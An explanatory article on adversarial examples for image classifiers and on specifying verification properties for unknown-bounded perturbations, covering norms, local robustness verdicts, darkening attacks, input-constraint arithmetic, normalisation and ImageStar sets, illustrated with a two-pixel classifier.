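# Unknown-bounded adversarial perturbations in image classifiers and how verification properties are specified for them

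## Adversarial examples and what a verifier proves

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digit 7 or the word "panda". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make them return the wrong label. An adversarial attack is a method for finding such a change. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that no change within stated limits alters the label. Anyone attempting the proof must first specify those limits, which is difficult when the strength of the change is unknown. In an unknown-bounded adversarial attack, the strength is known only to lie between a stated lower and upper limit. Such limits can be written in more than one way, and the same network may count as robust under one but not another.

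### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel intensities, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in MNIST, becomes 784 numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

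The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The most common such function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, and a verifier examines the network after they are fixed. The last layer produces a score for each class, often called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score (written as argmax). Many networks also convert the scores into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so the classifier picks the same class.

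A classifier with two pixels, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to check by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2)
- y0 = h1 + h2, the score of class 0
- y1 = 2·h2 + 0.1, the score of class 1

For the image (0.6, 0.4), the hidden units are 0.6 and 0.4 and the scores are y0 = 1.0 and y1 = 0.9, so the classifier answers 0. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which here is 0.1. Pixel values are never negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged and the margin simplifies to x1 − x2 − 0.1. The classifier therefore answers 0 when the first pixel is brighter than the second by more than 0.1. In the undisturbed image, usually called the clean image, the difference is 0.2.

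### Adversarial examples

Darkening the first pixel by 0.1 and brightening the second by 0.1 changes the image to (0.5, 0.5). The scores become 1.0 and 1.1, so the answer flips to class 1. If a person would still give both images the same label, then (0.5, 0.5) is an adversarial example, which is an input that closely resembles an original and keeps its true class, but that the network puts in a different class. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a photograph of a panda and an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye. The network labels the original correctly but mislabels the copy.

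Adversarial examples are older than deep learning, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces those against spam filters back to 2004. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They looked for the smallest change that would push a given image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They could not solve that problem exactly, so they approximated the answer with a standard optimisation routine. They altered a varied set of correctly classified pictures so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

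For one small digit-recognition network, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a larger standard deviation, 0.1, caused no errors. A network can therefore classify noisy test images correctly and still fail on a much fainter disturbance designed to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of their examples fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

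### Measuring the size of a disturbance

A proof about small changes requires a definition of "small". Carlini and Wagner describe three widely used measures, all of which mathematicians call norms. The change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) can illustrate each one.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, here 0.1.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, here √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14.
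- The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that differ, however far each has moved, here 2.

Which of two disturbances is smaller can depend on the measure. Darkening only the first pixel, from 0.6 to 0.4, changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.9, so the answer flips again. This disturbance has size 0.2 under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, which makes it larger than the earlier one, but its ℓ0 size is only 1. Which norm is more suitable depends on whether the opponent can put a sticker over one spot or faintly tint the whole picture.

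The limit on the perturbation is usually written as ε. Under ℓ∞ it is a fraction of the brightness scale, and under ℓ0 it is a whole number of pixels, so a value of ε is meaningless without its norm. None of the norms matches human sight, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, but they use them because most earlier work did. In their most extreme case, an invisible change to only the lowest-order bit of each pixel made Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, misclassify images.

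### Searching for one image, covering all of them

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares attacking a classifier with verifying it. Both tasks concern the input set, which contains every image that the limits allow. An attacker has to show that at least one image x in the set has a negative margin, while a verifier has to show that the margin is non-negative for every x in the set.

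Most attacks work by gradient descent. The attacker computes how the margin changes with each pixel, adjusts every pixel in the direction that lowers the margin, moves the image back within the limits if necessary, and repeats. This is fast and often succeeds. But the margin of a real network varies irregularly over the input set, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, the search can get stuck in a local minimum when a lower one exists elsewhere.

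The two-pixel classifier shows how testing can miss an adversarial example. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the input set is a square with four corners. The margins at (0.7, 0.5), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so testing only those corners would reveal no error. At the fourth corner, (0.5, 0.5), the margin is −0.1. Testing all four corners is easy, but the input set for a 784-pixel image has roughly 10^236 corners, and in a network with many layers the worst image need not be at a corner.

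*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a short proof of this point. Suppose the bad images make up a tiny fraction p of the input set, and an attacker draws N images from it independently and uniformly. The chance of missing every bad image is (1 − p)^N, which is about 99 per cent when p is one in a million and N is ten thousand. Gradient methods search far better than random sampling, so this figure is not an estimate of their failure rate. But with either method, a failed search supports a claim about all images only if something guarantees that the search would have found a bad one if one existed, and usually nothing does.

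Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner later wrote three new attacks and succeeded on every image they tried, which showed that the defended networks had been vulnerable all along.

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately created counterexamples that standard attacks miss. They trained 26 networks to misclassify images chosen in advance while resisting attack everywhere else, then discarded any planted image that a stronger attack could still find. This left 206 known counterexamples.

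A verifier proves a property for the whole input set. If each pixel of the image (0.6, 0.4) can change by up to 0.02, the margin x1 − x2 − 0.1 is lowest when the first pixel is as dark as the limits allow and the second is as bright. The margin there is 0.58 − 0.42 − 0.1 = 0.06, which is positive, so class 0 wins for every image in the set. This calculation covers infinitely many images, and no attack within these limits can change the class.

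Real networks do not reduce to a single formula like this, so verifiers typically compute a guaranteed lower limit on the margin and split the problem into smaller pieces when that limit is too loose. This can take a lot of computation, and NIST names computational complexity as the main limitation of formal verification. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose five pixels from a 28 by 28 image, before counting the values those pixels can take. Its verifier nevertheless proved 87.2 per cent of its candidate cases at five pixels on one family of networks, in 75 seconds on average, compared with 42.5 per cent for the strongest earlier method.

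### Local robustness and the three verdicts

The property in all these examples has a name, local robustness. Write S for the input set, f(x′) for the list of scores that the network gives to an image x′, and c for the reference class, the class that ought to win. The network is locally robust on S if

for all x′ in S: argmax f(x′) = c.

The property is "local" because S surrounds one particular image, so a proof for one photograph of a panda doesn't guarantee anything about the next photograph. Because the property must hold "for all" points in S, a single exception makes it false. The two-pixel classifier is locally robust when each pixel may change by up to 0.02, but not when each may change by up to 0.1, because (0.5, 0.5) is then an exception.

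Papers differ slightly in how they define c. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the image's true label, while Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, use the class the network assigns to the clean image. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies the clean image correctly. Papers also differ in how they define S. Many use all images within ε of the original under one of the norms, but *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) states the definition for any set of allowed perturbations. The more general definition is useful when the strength of a disturbance is unknown, because the images it can produce may not form a ball around the original.

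The idea of verifying single decisions goes back to *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016). Statistical measures of the time reported, for instance, the average distance to a misclassification over many images. Huang and colleagues took one image, a region around it in which every picture ought to have the same class, and a family of manipulations such as scratches or a change of camera angle. They cut the region into finite steps and searched it exhaustively, so that their method would find a misclassification if one existed for that region and that family. Verifiers have changed a great deal since, but the standard question is still whether a misclassification exists within a given region around a single image.

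Anyone who puts the question to a verifier today supplies a network, a property and a time limit. That is how Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define one verification instance. The answer is one of three verdicts:

- Verified: no image in the input set breaks the property.
- Violated: the verifier has found a counterexample, an image in the set that does break it.
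- Unknown: the verifier ran out of time or could not decide.

An "unknown" result leaves open whether the property holds. Zhang and colleagues report that even small networks have images for which no attack can find an adversarial example and no verifier can prove that none exists. A "verified" result can be wrong if the verifier has a bug. Zhou and colleagues used planted counterexamples to expose bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

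Even a correct verdict applies only to one network, one image and one bound, and it can be surprisingly sensitive to all three. Le and Cao trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They tried to verify 100 images on each network, allowing five minutes per image. All ten networks were about 99.5 per cent accurate, but at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.007 the share of images verified averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. Changing the bound had an even stronger effect, with the average share falling from 81.6 per cent at 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008.

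## Defining an attack whose strength is unknown

A disturbance can have a known pattern and an unknown strength. A lamp beside a camera brightens one side of every photograph, for example, and an engineer may know which side without knowing how bright the lamp will be. Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark*, a set of test problems for verifiers, write disturbances of this kind as a sum:

x_adv = x_org + Σ ε_i · x_i^attack, with l_i ≤ ε_i ≤ u_i for every i.

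This is called an unknown-bounded adversarial attack, or UBAA. Here x_org is the original image and x_adv is the perturbed one. Each x_i^attack is an attack image, a fixed pattern of pixel changes on the same grid as the original. Its coefficient ε_i sets how strongly the pattern appears, and l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest values the coefficient may take. Whoever writes the property chooses the attack images and the limits, and leaves only the coefficients unknown. ε_i is therefore a variable, unlike the ε of an ℓ∞ ball, which is a limit.

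Suppose the lamp is nearer to the first pixel of the two-pixel classifier, so the attack image is (1, 0.5), and the coefficient lies between 0 and 0.2. A coefficient of 0.1 turns the original (0.6, 0.4) into (0.7, 0.45), and a coefficient of 0.2 turns it into (0.8, 0.5). The margin x1 − x2 − 0.1 rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and then to 0.2, so this lamp does not change the classification at any allowed strength.

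Many ordinary disturbances fit the formula. An attack image of all ones brightens or darkens the whole picture evenly. If the attack image is a copy of the original, a coefficient of 0.1 makes every pixel 10 per cent brighter. Rotation does not fit, although *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) lists it with colour shifts and lighting changes as a way to fool a network. Rotating a picture moves brightness from one pixel to another, and the change at each pixel is not proportional to the angle, so no fixed attack image multiplied by a coefficient can reproduce it.

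### Where the definition comes from

Pal and colleagues study semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road or pedestrian, instead of giving the whole image one label. They say their attack was inspired by *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021), which extended verification from image classifiers to segmentation networks. Pal and Johnson worked on both papers.

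Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) had already used a sum of this form to verify classifiers in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*. They described a set of images as an anchor image plus generator images multiplied by coefficients, with linear constraints on the coefficients. A UBAA is the case in which each constraint limits a single coefficient. The input half of the definition therefore does not depend on segmentation and applies to classifiers unchanged.

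Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, from the same research group, give the most recent restatement in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025). They add up any number r of "noise images", whereas Pal and colleagues have one term per pixel, and they describe the coefficients as "unknown but bounded".

Control engineers were using the phrase "unknown but bounded" by February 1968, when F. C. Schweppe published "Recursive state estimation: Unknown but bounded errors and system inputs", which *Set-Membership Information Fusion for Multisensor Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (2017) cites. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) illustrates the assumption with wind acting on an aircraft. Nobody can predict the next gust, but gusts have a practical maximum.

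The attack's name may have come from control engineering. Tran and Johnson had both published on control systems that contain neural networks, so they could easily have met the phrase there, but this evidence is circumstantial, and Pal and colleagues credit only the 2021 paper by Tran and colleagues. The two fields also use the assumption differently. A control engineer uses measurements to rule out some of the possibilities, while a verifier has no measurements and must account for every coefficient that the limits allow.

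### One shared coefficient or one for each pixel

The number of coefficients determines the shape of the input set. With one attack image a and one coefficient t, the set is

{ x + t·a : l ≤ t ≤ u }.

This set is a line segment from x + l·a to x + u·a. All the pixels change together, in proportions that the attack image fixes. The set has only one degree of freedom, whether the image has 784 pixels or a million.

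If each pixel has its own coefficient, with an attack image that is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else, then pixel i ranges from x_i + l_i to x_i + u_i independently of the other pixels. The set of possible images is a box with one degree of freedom per pixel.

The ℓ∞ ball is the box in which every lower limit is −ε and every upper limit is +ε. *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV, builds this ball by subtracting 0.005 from each pixel to get a lower limit, adding 0.005 to get an upper limit, and clipping both to between 0 and 1 so that every pixel remains a valid brightness. An ℓ2 ball is not a UBAA if the image has more than one pixel, because how far one pixel may move depends on how far the others have moved, and separate intervals cannot represent that dependence.

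The two-pixel classifier shows how much the choice matters. Add the same t to both pixels of (0.6, 0.4). The margin becomes

(0.6 + t) − (0.4 + t) − 0.1 = 0.1.

The t cancels, so the margin stays at 0.1 for every t from −0.4 to 0.4, the range that keeps both pixels between 0 and 1. Brightening or darkening both pixels by the same amount within that range never changes the classifier's answer.

If the pixels change independently, by e1 and e2, the margin is 0.1 + e1 − e2. With changes of up to ε in either direction, the lowest margin is 0.1 − 2ε, at e1 = −ε and e2 = ε. It reaches zero at ε = 0.05, where the image is (0.55, 0.45) and both classes score 1.0. For any larger ε, the set contains images that the network assigns to class 1.

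A single coefficient offers no protection if the pattern is a bad one. With the attack image (−1, 1), a shared t darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, and the margin is 0.1 − 2t. That segment runs straight into the worst corner of the box. The same numerical limit, 0.1, therefore gives these results:

| Disturbance, limit 0.1 | Input set | Lowest margin | Locally robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
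| Same change to both pixels | Segment | 0.1 | Yes |
| Opposite changes to the two pixels | Segment | −0.1 | No |
| Independent changes | Box | −0.1 | No |

Both segments lie inside the box. A proof for the box covers every segment in it, and a counterexample on a segment is also a counterexample for the box. Neither inference works in reverse, so the first row of the table gives no assurance about independent changes, and a counterexample at a corner of the box does not show that uniform brightening is dangerous.

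The appropriate set depends on what causes the disturbance. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods (2022)* contrasts ε-balls, where pixels can change independently, with changes to features such as colour, which make pixels change together. It also points out that feature changes may be plainly visible, because neither a person nor a network should misclassify an image on account of them. A limit that would be far too large for independent pixel changes may therefore be reasonable for a change in lighting. Enclosing a lighting change in a box means having to prove the property for many speckled images that lighting could not produce, and the verifier may return "violated" because of one of them.

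A segment is not reliably easier to verify than a box, even though it has so few degrees of freedom. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, verified a network that finds kidneys in scans of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). One of their disturbances imitates beam hardening, an X-ray effect that makes the centre of a scan look too dark. Its one coefficient multiplies a pattern that is strongest at the centre and fades to zero at the edges. Another disturbance, also with one coefficient, darkens a single voxel. On the same scan, verification took 44 minutes for the single-voxel disturbance and 18 hours for beam hardening.

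The number of voxels affected probably explains the difference. The method adds a variable each time a ReLU unit's input could be either positive or negative. The single-voxel case ended with 18 variables and the beam-hardening case with 821. The computer ran out of memory when the dimming was allowed to range from 50 to 150 units across a thicker slab of the scan.

### Three meanings of "unknown-bounded"

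The name leaves room for misunderstanding, because "unknown" could describe the coefficient or the limit. Write x(ε) for the disturbed image that a list of coefficients ε produces, and c for the reference class. Three different properties could go by the same name:

- Known limits, unknown coefficients: for all ε with l ≤ ε ≤ u, argmax f(x(ε)) = c.
- An unknown limit: there is some U > 0 such that, for all ε with every |ε_i| ≤ U, argmax f(x(ε)) = c.
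- No limit: for all ε, argmax f(x(ε)) = c.

Pal and colleagues define the property with known limits, l and u, which are set before the verifier starts. "Unknown" means only that the answer must be right for every coefficient between l and u. The verifier does not estimate which coefficient an attacker will use.

When the limit U is unknown, stating only that the classification holds for some U is almost empty. A network's scores change continuously with its pixels, so if the reference class has the highest score on the clean image by any positive margin, it also has the highest score throughout some small neighbourhood of that image. For independent changes to the two-pixel classifier, both U = 0.04 and U = 0.0001 satisfy the statement. People want to know how large U can be, which takes a search rather than a single query to answer. Requiring the guarantee to hold for all U instead amounts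 to having no limit.

If every pixel has its own coefficient and the coefficients have no limit, the set contains every possible image, including perfect pictures of the other classes, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer could satisfy the property. The property can hold when the pixels share one coefficient. For example, the two-pixel classifier keeps the same answer however much that coefficient brightens the image, as long as the pixel values remain legal.

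In a worked example, Pal and colleagues once expand the abbreviation UBAA as "Unbounded Adversarial Attack". This is clearly a slip, because their next sentence sets upper and lower limits on the image expressly to keep the attack bounded. But a reader who first meets the term there could easily think it means an attack with no limit.

None of the three properties involves probability, and methods that introduce it prove something weaker. Hashemi and colleagues define robustness with the same "for all", but their method draws coefficients at random and proves a statement about further draws from the same distribution. In most of their experiments the guarantee is that, with 99.7 per cent confidence, at least 99.9 per cent of draws give scores inside a computed range. The two-pixel classifier shows the difference when each pixel can change independently by up to 0.051, just past the point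 where the margin reaches zero. The misclassified images then fill a triangle in one corner of the box, about one image in 5,200 if all are equally likely. A guarantee that at least 99.9 per cent of images stay in the same class would be true, even though the classifier is not locally robust.

An adversary aims for that corner, so the gap matters for security. It matters less for lighting changes from a lamp or a passing cloud, provided the assumed distribution is realistic. Hashemi and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee because it lets them analyse much larger networks. They analysed a street-scene network with 12.5 million parameters in about 18 minutes on average, and they consider exact methods unable to handle models of this size.

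### The darkening attack

Pal and colleagues' main test case darkens the bright parts of an image. Their pixel values run from 0 to 255. The attack image is −1 at every pixel brighter than a threshold d, which they set to 150, and 0 at every other pixel. A single coefficient multiplies it:

x_adv = x + ε · x_noise, with 1 − Δε ≤ ε ≤ 1.

At ε = 1, every pixel with a value above 150 loses one unit of brightness. A larger Δε gives a larger set.

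For an image with pixels of 200, 180 and 90 and a Δε of 0.1, the coefficient runs from 0.9 to 1. The first pixel then lies between 199 and 199.1, the second lies between 179 and 179.1, and the third stays at 90, so the set doesn't include the original image. Recovering the original requires a coefficient of 0, which the lower limit of 1 − Δε allows only if Δε is at least 1. The exception is an image with no pixel above 150, which the attack leaves unchanged. A "verified" verdict at Δε = 0.1 therefore covers only attacks at 90 to 100 per cent of full strength.

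Raising ε usually adds stronger disturbances, because an ℓ∞ ball grows outwards from the original image. The darkening set instead grows from the full-strength attack back towards the original, so raising Δε from 0.1 to 0.5 adds milder attacks. Making the attack stronger would require a different attack image or an upper limit above 1.

It might seem safe to assume that a network which withstands the strong attack will withstand the weak one too. For the two-pixel classifier that is correct, because its margin changes at a steady rate along any segment of legal images. If both ends are right, everything between them is right. Deeper networks do not have this property, and two ReLU units are enough to break it. Suppose that the margin along the segment is

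ReLU(ε − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − ε) − 0.1.

The margin is 0.4 on the original image (ε = 0). For ε between 0.9 and 1, the margin never falls below 0.3, so a verifier would correctly return "verified" for Δε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5, the margin is −0.1 and the network misclassifies the image.

An ordinary 8-bit image file can store only whole-number pixel values. If Δε is below 1, the only coefficient in the range that turns a pixel of 200 into another whole number is ε = 1. The verifier covers infinitely many images, but only one of them could exist as an 8-bit file, and running the network once on that image would be enough to check the property for stored images. The others matter only if an earlier step, such as rescaling or averaging, can give the network fractional values.

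The worked example in the same paper describes a different set. Two pixels in a 4 by 4 image have the value 254. The query lets each of them vary independently from 253 to 254 and keeps the other fourteen fixed. The set therefore includes the original image and contains four images with whole-number pixel values: neither pixel darkened, either one alone, or both.

With its threshold of 150, the darkening formula would darken 13 of the 16 pixels in the same image by the same amount. Both versions are legitimate UBAAs, but a reader who has only the formula would misjudge what the query covers and could not tell whether the original image is in the set.

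### Sets that exclude the original image

Other darkening attacks also define sets that exclude the original image, sometimes by a wide margin. In Stuart and Duggirala's version, a voxel brighter than a threshold gets a new intensity between 0 and ε times its old one, so ε measures the width of the set but not its distance from the clean scan. With ε = 0.005, a voxel of intensity 200 ends up between 0 and 1, which is almost black. If the intensity instead fell by at most 0.5 per cent, the voxel would lie between 199 and 200, an interval of the same width but close to the original.

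Hashemi and colleagues darken randomly chosen pixels whose red, green and blue values all exceed 150, with a separate coefficient for each colour value. The strongest darkening reduces a value to zero, and even the weakest lowers it, so this set also excludes the original image.

With one coefficient per pixel, the set includes the original image exactly when every pixel's interval includes zero change. Published results sometimes also show whether the original is in the set. Hashemi and colleagues call an output pixel robust if its label matches the clean one under every allowed disturbance, non-robust if it differs under every one, and unknown if it matches under some and differs under others. If the set includes the original, every label matches the clean one in at least that case, so no pixel can be non-robust. A report of non-robust pixels therefore implies that the original is missing.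 Stuart and Duggirala, for example, darkened 50 voxels of one scan and counted 41 output voxels as provably misclassified. If "misclassified" means different from the clean scan's result, as their definition of fragility suggests, the set did not include the clean scan.

The two-pixel classifier can produce the same effect. If the attack darkens only the first pixel, by 0.15 at full strength, the margin is 0.1 − 0.15ε. With ε between 0.9 and 1, the margin is between −0.035 and −0.05, so the network misclassifies every image in the set. If the lower limit on ε is reduced to 0, the set also contains the original image and all the mild attacks, which the network classifies correctly up to two-thirds of full strength. The verdict is "violated" for both queries, although the network fails throughout the first set and only under strong attack in the second.

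Leaving out the original image can be the right decision. If a scanner always dims the centre of its images by at least 50 units, an undimmed scan will never reach the network, so a set that starts at 50, as Stuart and Duggirala's beam-hardening sets do, describes the real conditions better than one that starts at 0. Leaving out the original is harder to justify in the darkening benchmark, since an attacker who can subtract one unit of brightness can presumably subtract half a unit. Setting Δε = 1 adds the original and every weaker attack to the set, but gives the verifier a larger set to cover.

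## Writing the input constraints

Before a verifier can check a network against an attack, the writer of the property has to translate the attack's definition into limits on the network's input values. For a box, this takes five steps: fix the pixel scale, decide which pixels may change, compute a lower and an upper limit for each, clip the limits to valid brightness values, and carry them through the network's preprocessing. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a mistake in any of them produces a different input set, and the mistake won't be visible in the verdict.

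### Scale, limits and clipping

Most image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks work with values from 0 to 1. Dividing by 255 converts the first scale to the second, so a limit of 8 grey levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.0314. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) instead uses pixel values of 0, 1/256, …, 255/256, which makes white about 0.996 and 8 levels 0.03125. The difference is tiny, but the image and its limits should use the same convention.

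Confusing the two scales altogether is a much more serious mistake. The darkening attack changes only pixels brighter than 150. If the image is already on the 0-to-1 scale, no pixel exceeds 150, so the input set contains only the original image. The verifier then returns "verified" for every image that the network classifies correctly. On this scale the threshold should be 150/255, or about 0.588. Counting the pixels that are free to change reveals the mistake. When Tran and colleagues darkened MNIST digits, thresholds of 250, 245 and 240 left an average of 15, 21 and 25 of the 784 pixels free.

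A pixel that must stay fixed gets equal lower and upper limits. A pixel x that may change by up to ε gets

lower = max(x − ε, 0) and upper = min(x + ε, 1).

With a limit of 8 grey levels, a pixel of 250 ranges from 242 to 255, and a pixel of 3 ranges from 0 to 11.

Clipping the limits to the valid pixel range can change whether a property holds. The two-pixel classifier assigns the image (0.98, 0.95) to class 1, with scores of 1.93 for class 0 and 2.0 for class 1. If each pixel may change by up to 0.04, unclipped limits allow the image (1.02, 0.91), where class 0 scores higher, 1.93 to 1.92. That image is invalid because brightness cannot exceed 1. With clipped limits, the worst case is (1, 0.91), where class 1 still scores higher, 1.92 to 1.91, so the property holds.

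A limit on brightness is also easy to confuse with a limit on the change in brightness, because NNV accepts both. Its segmentation tutorial supplies the lowest and highest brightness of each pixel. The user guide page *Set Representations* instead supplies an image and the lowest and highest change at each pixel. Its example uses −ε and +ε everywhere, without clipping. With clipping, the lower limit on the change for a pixel of brightness x is the larger of −ε and −x, and the upper limit is the smaller of ε and 1 − x.

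### Unequal limits

Clipping makes some limits unequal, since a white pixel can only get darker. The disturbance itself may also be uneven. A lamp only adds light, and dirt in one corner of a lens affects only the pixels behind it. The UBAA definition allows for both cases because each coefficient has its own lower and upper limit.

In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues give each pixel one bound for negative changes and another for positive ones. They illustrate the benefit with a classifier that takes a single number and changes its answer at 0.5. For the input 0.3, the largest symmetric interval with a constant answer is [0.1, 0.5], because the limit of 0.2 on the right also applies on the left. Separate bounds extend the interval to [0, 0.5].

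The gain can be much larger with more pixels. For the image (0.6, 0.4), the two-pixel classifier has a lowest margin of 0.02 when each pixel may change by 0.04 in either direction. Also letting the first pixel brighten to 1 and the second darken to 0 keeps the lowest margin at 0.02 and gives a box with about 30 times the area.

Li and colleagues choose their bounds by searching for the largest box on which the network's classification stays the same. Those bounds describe the network, but the limits in an attack should describe the disturbance. A writer who widens the limits where the network is strong and narrows them where it is weak will verify the network against a disturbance that may never occur.

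### Normalisation

Many networks expect standardised inputs, which means that each colour channel has had its mean μ subtracted and has then been divided by its standard deviation σ. The interval from l to u becomes

(l − μ)/σ to (u − μ)/σ.

Subtracting the mean shifts both ends of a pixel's allowed interval equally, so only dividing by the standard deviation changes the interval's width. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a limit of 8 grey levels, or 0.0314 on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 0.157.

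The standard deviation usually differs between channels. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010. In standardised units, the same 8 levels become 0.1551, 0.1573 and 0.1561, so a single limit in those units would allow slightly different brightness changes in the three channels.

If the division by 0.2 is missing or happens twice, the limit is wrong by a factor of five:

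| Division by 0.2 | Limit given to the network | Change this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 0.0314 | 1.6 grey levels |
| Done once | 0.157 | 8 grey levels |
| Done twice | 0.784 | 40 grey levels |

Suppose the two-pixel classifier expected pixels standardised with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its weights were adjusted so that its answers stayed the same. A writer who wants to test changes of 0.1 but doesn't divide by 0.2 tests changes of only 0.02, and gets "verified" although the network fails at 0.1. A writer who wants to test changes of 0.02 but divides twice tests changes of 0.1, and gets "violated" although the network is robust at 0.02.

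Standardising the input limits is an easy mistake when the network already standardises the image, and it divides the limits by the standard deviation twice. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the network's first layer standardises the image so that the certified bounds stay in the original pixel units. The input limits for such a network should also be written in those units.

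Clipping has to either happen before standardisation or use the standardised range. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the valid brightness range of 0 to 1 becomes −2.5 to 2.5. Clipping standardised values to between 0 and 1 would preserve only the original brightnesses from 0.5 to 0.7 and turn every darker pixel mid-grey.

Two checks catch most of these errors. The first is to run the network on the undisturbed image, in exactly the form the constraints use, and compare the scores with those from normal use. That would expose a wrongly converted image but not a wrongly converted limit, so the second check is to convert a few limits back into grey levels.

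### ImageStars

A box needs only two numbers per pixel, but it cannot tie the change in one pixel to the change in another. The sets that Tran and colleagues call ImageStars can. An ImageStar contains every image

x = c + Σ α_i · v_i, with Cα ≤ d.

Here c is the anchor image, and each v_i is a generator image that serves as an attack image. The list α holds the coefficients. Each row of the matrix C, together with the matching entry in the list of numbers d, sets one linear constraint on the coefficients.

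Tran and colleagues illustrate this with a 4 by 4 grey image in which a disturbance b, between −2 and 2, affects a single pixel of value 4. The anchor is the original image. There is one generator, with a 1 at the disturbed pixel and 0 at the other fifteen. The condition −2 ≤ b ≤ 2 becomes two rows:

- 1·α ≤ 2
- −1·α ≤ 2

C is therefore the column (1, −1), and d is the column (2, 2). The pixel ranges from 2 to 6, and everything else stays fixed.

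A box could also describe that set. But if the generator has a second 1, at another pixel, the two pixels must rise and fall together, whereas a box with the same limits would let them vary independently. The darkening attack also uses one coefficient to darken all the bright pixels together, and for Δε = 0.1 the rows are α ≤ 1 and −α ≤ −0.9.

Constraints can also link separate coefficients. Suppose the two pixels of (0.6, 0.4) change by e1 and e2, each by at most 0.1, but a soft shadow never changes neighbouring pixels by amounts more than 0.05 apart. Four rows limit the individual changes, and two more express the link:

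- e1 − e2 ≤ 0.05
- e2 − e1 ≤ 0.05

With the last two rows, the margin 0.1 + e1 − e2 is at least 0.05, so the classifier is robust. Without them, the margin can fall to −0.1. Each pixel has the same range in both cases, so lower and upper limits alone could not distinguish the two cases.

ImageStars also make normalisation simpler. Tran and colleagues prove that scaling multiplies the anchor and the generators, while adding an offset moves only the anchor, and neither changes the constraints. Standardising an ImageStar therefore means replacing c with (c − μ)/σ and each v_i with v_i/σ. The coefficients keep their original units. Subtracting the mean from a generator would be wrong because a generator is a difference between two images, so the mean cancels out.

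Clipping is harder. Requiring every pixel to stay between 0 and 1 adds two linear constraints per pixel, but this can rule out every nonzero perturbation when the attack has only one coefficient. Suppose the attack adds the same t to every pixel. A pure white pixel forces t to be at most 0, and a pure black one forces it to be at least 0. A white digit on a black background has both, so t must be 0 and the image cannot change.

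A real camera saturates instead: white pixels stay white while the others go on brightening. As more pixels reach white, the path through the possible images bends, and linear constraints cannot describe a bent path exactly. One solution is to do the clipping inside the network, using the fact that

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

equals x between 0 and 1, equals 0 below that range, and equals 1 above it. Extra layers in front of the classifier can take t as their input, add t times the attack image to the original, clip the result and pass it on. The input set is then an interval for one number, which even a verifier limited to boxes can handle. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* takes the same general approach to disturbances that interval-based formats cannot express. Its tool, VeriS, builds a subnetwork that encodes the disturbance and joins it to the original network.

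### Enclosing a set in a box

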